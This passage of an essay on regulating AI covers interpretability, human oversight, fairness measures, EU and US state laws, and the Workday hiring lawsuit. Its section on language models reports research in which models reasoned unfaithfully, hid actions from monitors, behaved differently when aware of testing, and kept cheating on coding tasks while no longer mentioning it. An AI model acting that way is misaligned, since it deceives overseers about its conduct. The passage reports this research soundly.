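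Sometimes LIME and SHAP give different explanations that are both right, because they measure different things. Suppose the bank's model treats two missed payments the same as three or four. If LIME varies the baker's record only within that range, her score won't change and missed payments will get almost no weight. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, who has missed fewer payments, and gives missed payments the most weight. A bank that ran both could put whichever reason it preferred in her letter. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that a developer can even build a model that discriminates by race while both methods attribute its decisions to harmless features.

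### The case for readable models

Rudin concludes that developers should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones. Her argument has five main premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model.
2. People cannot tell which explanations are wrong, so they cannot rely on any of them.
3. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
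4. Complex models invite human error in the decisions around them.
5. Readable models are usually about as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, as in lending or criminal justice.

The first premise holds for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, but a partial explanation, such as "Your missed payments lowered your score", can be true even though it is incomplete. The second premise is stronger. If an explanation model agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and the baker cannot tell whether she is one of them. The bank could check whether the two models agree in her case, but they can agree for different reasons, as the race example shows.

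Rudin gives the example of heat maps that highlight the parts of a picture an image classifier responded to. Her map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as her map for "transverse flute". The maps don't show how the classifier interpreted the parts they highlight.

The fourth premise concerns how models are used in practice. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is supposed to consider separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission at once in a readable model.

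As evidence for the fifth, she reports that a list of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. This comparison is weaker support than it looks, because COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is a trade secret, and it may not be a good example of what complex models can do. Her work on New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read the models, they were able to find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

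### How often accuracy suffers

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the fifth premise for many tabular datasets, the kind banks have, but with large exceptions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite a recent comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

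The exceptions appear in *XNNTab* (2025), which reports results on seven datasets. It measures performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both false alarms and misses. On one dataset, logistic regression, a traditional readable method, scored 0.701, and XGBoost, a popular complex method, scored 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree on each dataset trailed XGBoost by 0.015 in the best cases and 0.19 in the worst.

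Newer methods narrow the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models, but partly by counting a model as "readable" when some of its reasoning is still hidden. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested models that predict by weighting past cases and show the weight of each. On 55 datasets, their accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of their opaque counterpart's and about half a point below that of the most accurate version. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, half a point would mean about 500 more mistakes. A loan officer could see which past borrowers the model treated as similar to an applicant, but could not follow how its neural network judged that similarity.

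Billa and colleagues tested 16 methods for building readable models on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably the best, and the measurable characteristics of a dataset were little help in choosing one. A supplier that gets a poor result from one readable method therefore hasn't shown that readable models don't work for its data. Trying several takes time, especially as the methods that produce the simplest models were slow to train. The study compared readable methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, a supplier loses by choosing a readable model.

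For a loan like the baker's, it seems reasonable to expect a readable model to be nearly as accurate as a more complex one, and to ask a supplier that disagrees for its figures. The argument is much weaker for X-rays or free text. Nobody knows how to write a one-page scoring table for those, although Rudin maintains that developers can make image models partly readable without losing accuracy.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

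Article 14 assumes that people who can interpret an output will notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), an early and influential test of this assumption by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, gave reason to doubt it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some could also see the formula behind them. People who saw a formula with only two features became better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

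For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Surprisingly, participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The likely cause was information overload, because the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout. This result also limits what Rudin's proposal can achieve, since a readable formula and a completely faithful explanation still did not help ordinary users in the moment. Readable models may be more useful to auditors who can study them for a week than to loan officers who have ten minutes to decide.

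The newest meta-analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), pools 33 studies of tasks in which people chose between options. People who had both an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had only the prediction by just 0.09. At 0.09, a randomly chosen person with both would do better than a randomly chosen person with only the prediction between 52 and 53 times in 100. Even this may overstate the benefit of explanations, since the effect was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. The effects of feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

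A small average change can result from help in some cases and harm in others. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether 12 pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without help from an AI that was wrong about two of them. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with each form of help.

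| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the best overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. If people always reacted as they did here, such explanations would beat the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But oversight exists for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases written explanations hurt accuracy the most. They came from GPT-4V, an older language model that had to justify a different model's prediction, so they could sound convincing without reporting anything the diagnostic model had computed.

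Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, and their expertise helped them resist the AI's mistakes. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before forming their own view. A bank therefore takes more risk by displaying the score at the top of every file than by showing it after staff have formed their own view.

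*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that written explanations, however persuasive, made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions without making their decisions much more accurate. But there is some evidence that explanations can help. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could delegate each task to an AI. Those who had received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often, with better results.

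Explanations may help people work with an AI only when they also get feedback on the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, it did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, explanations may do little for loan officers, because an officer who approves a loan may wait years to see whether the borrower repays, and one who refuses a loan will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

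### What internal inspection can show about language models

A recruiter might use a large language model to rank job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. Such a model has billions of internal numbers and nobody wrote its rules, so a person cannot read it like a scoring table.

Researchers can explain some individual answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic built a simplified stand-in for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how its parts influenced one another. Most of the active parts corresponded to a recognisable idea. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas pattern in the original model with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence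 that an explanation is faithful to the model than a chart of feature weights, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the predicted effect.

In the same work, the method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It could take hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, which is far shorter than a stack of CVs. Later in 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with the idea of being tested and found that the model misbehaved more often. Inspection can therefore expose a problem that ordinary tests would miss. But that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a technique behind much of this research, were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave the technique lower priority.

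As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a method that fully accounts for how a large model reached a decision. Researchers can show that a pattern inside a model is active and that altering it changes the answer, but they cannot yet rule out other influences. So a recruiter who found no sign of ethnicity in the parts of the model that researchers understand could not conclude that ethnicity had no influence.

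### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but evidence suggests this text may not show how the model reached its answer, so a recruiter has reason to be cautious about treating it as the explanation. When the Anthropic team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, they saw one internal path approximate the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

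In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but these figures are low enough that nobody should assume a model's reasoning is complete without testing it.

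Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor when the task required many written steps. Ranking candidates probably doesn't require many written steps, so a foreign surname could lower someone's position without leaving any trace in the written reasoning.

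A law could make a model's written reasoning even less reliable as evidence of how it makes decisions. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. If regulators judged hiring systems by whether their written reasoning looked fair, developers would have a reason to train them to produce fair-looking text, even if their decisions were unfair.

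### Proposals to require or fund interpretability

Rudin suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She thinks the market won't solve the problem by itself, because a company that charges for each prediction can't make much money from a model consisting of three rules that fit on a card.

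The milder rule seems practical for lending, where many readable methods exist. But the company with a complex model to sell would run the comparison, and it could test one badly tuned decision tree and report that readable models fail. Billa and colleagues found that no method is reliably the best, so a regulator would have to require the company to test several, or let outsiders try on the same data.

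For large language models, most proposals are to fund research. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an interpretability research programme under DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei called on companies, governments and academics to invest more, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. But he opposed requiring companies to inspect their models at this stage, because the methods are so immature that it isn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability when they test models.

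A law can sometimes demand what no existing method provides. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers, who did not yet have the technology, to cut some exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years. The deadlines slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Inspectors could measure those emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how well someone understands a language model, so a duty to make it "interpretable" could reward whichever company wrote the most plausible explanations. The skin-diagnosis experiment suggests that people would believe them.

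A law can still forbid certain uses until better methods exist. Colorado's draft requirement to explain decisions accurately comes close to doing so. A bank might respond by not using language models for credit decisions. This would protect the baker from invented reasons, but she would also lose any improvement in accuracy the models might bring.

Regulators could also test the people who oversee a system under Article 14. They could require a bank to mix some applications with known scoring errors into its officers' normal work. The bank would then report how many of these the officers catch with and without the supplier's explanations. The test would work for both a scoring table and a neural network, and it would not require prior agreement on what interpretability means.

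## What it means to require fairness

A bank can fully understand its lending formula and still discriminate with it. Suppose the formula deducts points for living in a certain district, and most people there belong to one ethnic minority. A loan officer could explain each refusal accurately, but people from that minority would still get fewer loans. To prevent this, a law has to define what counts as unfair.

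### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The bank would do this if it set a higher pass mark for women, or if it put the district into the formula to keep the minority out. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or system that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it to.

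A disparity alone doesn't break the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that it was related to performing the work. Congress wrote this approach into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Applicants must show that a specific practice causes a disparity, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicants win if the employer refuses an alternative that would meet its needs equally well with a smaller disparity. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, and lets a company justify a disparity by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

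Removing race from a model's data rules out only the most obvious disparate treatment. Districts, first names and gaps in employment correlate with race, so the model can still have a disparate impact.

### Three measures and why they conflict

Statisticians have proposed many ways to measure whether a model treats groups equally. Three of them dominate the debate. For the lending model, they would mean:

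- Equal selection rates: the bank approves the same share of applicants from each group.
- Equal error rates: the model wrongly flags the same share of good borrowers in each group, and misses the same share of defaulters.
- Equal precision: when the model flags someone as a likely defaulter, it is right equally often for each group.

Suppose 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B apply for loans. If the bank lent to everyone, 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B would default. (Real default rates are much lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) The model flags 80% of the people in each group who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

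| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters whom the model flags | 400 | 160 |
| Good borrowers whom the model flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of all applicants flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The model has equal precision, but a good borrower from Group A is four times as likely to get a wrongful refusal as one from Group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this follows from the arithmetic. Her formula is

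f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where *f* is the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly flags, *p* the group's true default rate, *v* the model's precision, and *c* the share of defaulters it catches. For Group A, *f* is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For Group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups, *f* must differ whenever *p* does.

The conflict disappears if both groups have the same true default rate, or if the model never flags a good borrower, which makes *v* 1 and *f* zero for both groups. A better model that still flags some good borrowers only shrinks the gap. With a precision of 95%, the model would wrongly flag about 4% of good borrowers in Group A and 1% in Group B, which is still a ratio of four to one.

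The bank could equalise the error rates by making the model worse for Group B. If it wrongly flagged another 120 good borrowers there, the share would be 20% in both groups, but half of Group B's flags would be wrong and nobody in Group A would gain. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) and criticise how often fairness methods achieve equality this way. Improving the model for Group A would be better, but that takes better data or a better method.

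Equal selection rates conflict with accuracy even when the model's predictions are perfect. Suppose the bank refused 350 people from each group. Even with a model that predicted every default, it would have to approve 150 people from Group A who would default and refuse 150 people from Group B who would repay.

Much of the argument over COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, came from a conflict between two measures of fairness. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white ones. The tool's developer replied that its ratings were about equally precise for both groups, since police later rearrested 63% of the Black defendants rated higher risk and 59% of the white ones. Both sets of figures were right. Because the overall rearrest rates differed, at about 51%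 for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, the tool could not have done well on both measures without making far fewer mistakes.

The "true" rates are also open to challenge. Rearrests depend partly on where police patrol, and defaults depend partly on the interest that lenders charge. If banks have long charged Group A higher interest, some of its defaults result from that. A model can have equal error rates across groups when measured against these records and still carry past unfairness into new decisions.

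### Whether a law should choose a measure

If a law requires fairness without naming a measure, a company can pick the one that makes it look best. The bank could truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, even though it wrongly flags Group A's good borrowers four times as often as the other group's. Naming a measure in the statute would give companies a target and let officials compare them. New York City comes close to this, because the audits it requires for hiring tools compare selection rates.

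The argument against a single measure of fairness is that the worst mistake differs between uses. In cancer screening, it is usually a missed tumour, so patients have most reason to care whether the system finds the same share of cancers in each group. In lending, wrongly refusing a loan can hurt the applicant, but so can approving one they can't repay, which leaves them with debts and a damaged credit record. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel warn in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that forcing error rates to match across groups can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

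A legislature could instead make companies report several fairness measures and justify any large gaps, without setting a target for any measure. This seems better, although a bank could not be sure in advance that a court would accept its justification.

Some critics think no set of measures would be enough. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, examines how European courts decide discrimination cases. Judges decide case by case which people to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be to count, and what justifies it, and they have rarely set a number that a programmer could build into software. The paper proposes a statistic that could inform judges without replacing their judgment. It compares outcomes among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. If the bank refuses more people from Group A overall but treats people on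 the same income alike, the statistic would show that income accounts for the gap. A judge would still have to decide whether income justifies the gap, since Group A may earn less because of discrimination at work.

Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that researchers tend to measure the model and leave out the people and institutions around it. If loan officers override low scores mainly for applicants who remind them of themselves, a bank can lend unfairly even when its model has equal error rates across groups. A model that performs equally well for two groups in a city may also fail one of them in the countryside.

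These are good reasons not to accept a favourable number as proof of fairness, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. A gap of four to one needs an explanation, even if nobody can say beforehand which explanations would be acceptable. Without the figures, the bank might never learn that the gap exists.

### Article 10 and the use of sensitive data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act does not specify a measure of fairness, and Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups. The article will apply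 to new credit-scoring and recruitment systems from December 2027.

Developers must take particular care when a system's outputs affect its future inputs. In lending, for example, if a model underrates applicants from Group A, the lender will reject them and never collect the repayment data that would correct the model.

To find out whether its model refuses too many Roma applicants, the supplier has to know which applicants are Roma. EU data-protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not restricted in this way, so companies can test for differences in them more easily. The original Article 10 made an exception for bias testing, but only for developers of high-risk systems.

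The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. According to the European Parliament's summary of the legislation, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both developers and deployers of other AI systems. The bank could therefore run its own test without waiting for its supplier.

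The main dispute was over the safeguards. Mondaq reports that the EU's data-protection authorities warned in January 2026 that the reform must not weaken personal data protection, and that the use of sensitive data to detect bias was among their chief concerns. Negotiators then restored a standard of "strict necessity", according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. DLA Piper explains that a developer of a high-risk system must also be unable to get the same result with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

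The amendments took effect in July 2026, so companies may already do some of the testing that Article 10 will require from late 2027. But the exception does not oblige them to collect ethnic data, and applicants may not want to give it. Small groups are also hard to test. Suppose 50 of the bank's 5,000 applicants are Roma, and the bank refuses 15 of them (30%) and 20% of everyone else. Even if the model refused Roma applicants at the same 20% rate, chance would produce at least 15 refusals in about one of every 16 such samples. The bank would need several years of records, or data pooled with other banks, to distinguish a real bias of that size from chance.

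### A test of language models in hiring

Examining training data is even less practical for a recruiter who uses a large language model, because the data includes much of the public internet and the recruiter cannot see it. The recruiter can test the model's outputs, but the result may depend heavily on how realistic the test is.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked commercial and freely available models whether to interview job candidates. They changed the names on otherwise identical CVs to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only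 the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the instruction not to discriminate no longer removed most of the bias.

The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. When the researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with race and gender, the differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. This is one of the more practical uses of interpretability so far, but it requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

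The bias may run in a different direction in other uses. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues found that Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so an employer or bank would do better to test its current model, with its own instructions and realistic applications, than to assume either result still holds.

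### Illinois's HB 3773

In Illinois, HB 3773 prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of" discriminating on a protected ground, whether or not they intended to discriminate. The law, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on 1 January 2026, covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline and dismissal. Employers also may not use postal codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and they must tell staff and applicants when they use AI for these decisions.

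If a recruiter's language model marked down women because of an instruction about company culture, the employer could be liable under Illinois law even if nobody noticed. The law does not require employers to test for this, or state how large a difference must be to create liability. But people can complain to the Illinois Department of Human Rights and eventually sue, so a careful employer has a reason to test anyway. Testing may be difficult for a small firm, which has few applicants to compare and depends on a software supplier that the law does not directly cover.

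### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination its intended uses might create. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. A company that met these specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

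The act never took effect, because the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026, about a month after xAI sued to block it. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) groups xAI's claims into four theories: that the act violated free speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. The Justice Department's complaint relied only on equal protection.

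The lawsuit probably hastened the repeal, but the act was already in trouble. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it, the attorney general had criticised it, and legislators had twice tried and failed to amend it in 2025. No court has ruled on xAI's claims or the department's.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the repeal for removing important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. The privacy group also objects that the new act exempts many of the industries most likely to use these tools and gives individuals no right to sue under it.

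People can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws. The Colorado General Assembly confirmed in SB 26-189 that both developers and deployers can be liable when a covered tool materially influences a discriminatory decision. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or agreed, and in that case neither company can use their contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The lending model's supplier therefore has a reason to avoid bias. But EPIC is right that an important protection has been lost, because people sue only when they already suspect discrimination.

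The lawsuit remains open. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the April order, which bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation. The order also largely settles when xAI's 28 days to seek an injunction begin, by counting them from the "final adoption of rulemaking" under the 2024 act or its replacement. The docket showed no such motion by mid-November. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot, although the order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

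### The equal-protection argument

The Justice Department's main argument matters even though the act is gone, because it could affect any law that requires companies to prevent unintended discrimination. The table lists the argument's premises beside the replies that defenders of civil-rights law can make.

| The department's premises | The civil-rights reply |
|---|---|
| The act made companies responsible for unintended disparities as well as deliberate discrimination. | It covered only unlawful disparities, so a company could keep one that it could justify. |
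| Every system's outputs will include some disparities between groups. | So do the results of hiring tests and credit rules, and courts have handled those since 1971. |
| A company that fears liability will adjust its system until the disparities disappear. | It can drop a factor that doesn't predict repayment, correct bad data, or choose an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. |
| Adjusting results by race or sex is disparate treatment. | Separate pass marks for each race would be, but changing a rule for everyone is not. |
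| A state that pressures companies into disparate treatment violates the Equal Protection Clause. | By this reasoning, the ban on disparate impact in federal employment law would also fall, and the Supreme Court has never struck it down. |

The effect of a fairness requirement depends on how companies respond. The department expects that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". That would be true of a law that demanded equal selection rates. If 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B default, even a bank with a perfect model could comply only by refusing good borrowers from Group B or approving defaulters from Group A. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump similarly accused Colorado of forcing AI models to produce "false results", but Colorado did not demand equal rates. If the bank found that its software confused people with similar surnames, fixing the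 error would reduce a disparity and make the model more accurate.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. By analogy, a bank takes less legal risk if it compares the fairness of several models before choosing one than if it changes people's scores afterwards. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. It has not yet done so, and the present Court is more sceptical of race-conscious policies than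 the Court of 2009.

A law that sets a target for a specific fairness measure is open to the department's argument, because some companies will have to adjust results by group to reach the target. Leaving the measure unspecified exposes the law to xAI's complaint of vagueness, and cautious companies may equalise results anyway. A duty to test, explain large gaps and consider alternatives avoids the worst of both problems, though anyone who thinks companies should not examine results by race at all would still challenge it.

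The department also objected that the act authorised discrimination, because it exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This is harder for Colorado to answer, since the exemption openly favoured some race-conscious uses. The state could reply that an exemption from one statute does not permit what other laws forbid. Either way, the objection is no reason to abandon the duty of care, since a legislature could keep it and leave out the exemption.

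### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The administration had already stopped using disparate impact itself. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of 23 April 2025 directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, to eliminate the theory from civil-rights enforcement. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. Later in 2025, it closed its pending disparate-impact complaints, and the Justice Department removed the concept from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the lending rule.

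The statutes have not changed, so employers can still lose a private lawsuit over disparate impact under Title VII, and states can still enforce their own laws. But when the EEOC pursued these cases, it could demand a company's records and investigate a pattern at no charge to the applicant. Now an applicant who suspects a hiring algorithm of discrimination has to find a lawyer willing to pay for experts and litigate to get the company's data.

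A separate order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort their output, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. The order also has its own transparency requirement, since vendors can show neutrality partly by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications and evaluations.

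The order covers only federal purchases, so it does not apply to the bank's scoring model. It could still affect other customers, because developers often sell the same language model to everyone. A developer that stops its model from marking down CVs with Black-sounding names is making the model more accurate, and the order gives no clear reason to object. But the order criticises the "manipulation" of how race and sex appear in a model's outputs, and a cautious developer might avoid some corrections rather than argue about whether they count as manipulation.

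### *Mobley v. Workday*

Now that federal agencies have stepped back, the main American test of disparate impact in AI hiring is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the rejections often came within minutes.

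Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". If true, this would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it does not answer a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can screen out older or disabled people based on facts such as a gap in employment without recording their age or health.

Judge Rita Lin has let most of *Mobley v. Workday* proceed. She ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, and in May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join together in an age claim. In March 2026 she rejected the argument that federal age-discrimination law protects employees but not applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts outside California have accepted that argument, so it is stronger than Bussing suggests in *What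 the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the point early, so a higher court may not consider it for years.

In June, Lin also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law. The plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a company in this position can be liable for its own conduct, even to applicants who live and applied for jobs in other states. Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, so this could affect many companies besides Workday.

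The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups. In June, however, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, as Law360 also reports. There is a case for this protection, because companies might test less if they had to give every bad result to their opponents. But a company that keeps its results private should not expect the public to put much trust in its assurance that the tests went well.

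Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it opposed class certification on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. To belong, someone must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also says that employers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on. The applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over does not include it. Their claim therefore has the same problem as the EU's bias tests, because nobody can measure a difference between groups without knowing who belongs to which.

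Workday also points out that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people join such a case after employers reject them. Their statements would describe rejections at both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection more likely. A fair comparison would use the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, with and without the features.

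The applicants' more serious problem may be that they lack proof they were screened. Most of them could not have known whether an employer had switched a feature on, and for most of the period in dispute few employers had to tell them. Notice requirements in Illinois and, from January, in Colorado would give future applicants some of that evidence. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

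## Who checks: bias audits, access and enforcement

Workday says it tests its hiring tools rigorously, but the applicants suing it have not seen the results. Outsiders have similarly little evidence of whether companies meet most of their duties under AI law. The argument that requirements create trust depends on companies complying and telling the truth, so someone has to check whether they do.

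In an audit, someone independent of the developer and the deployer examines a system against stated criteria and reports the findings. In a self-assessment, the company examines its own system. A certifier goes further than an auditor and declares that the system meets a standard. An auditor can properly complete an audit of a system that performs very badly, but a certifier should refuse to certify that system.

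### New York City's hiring law

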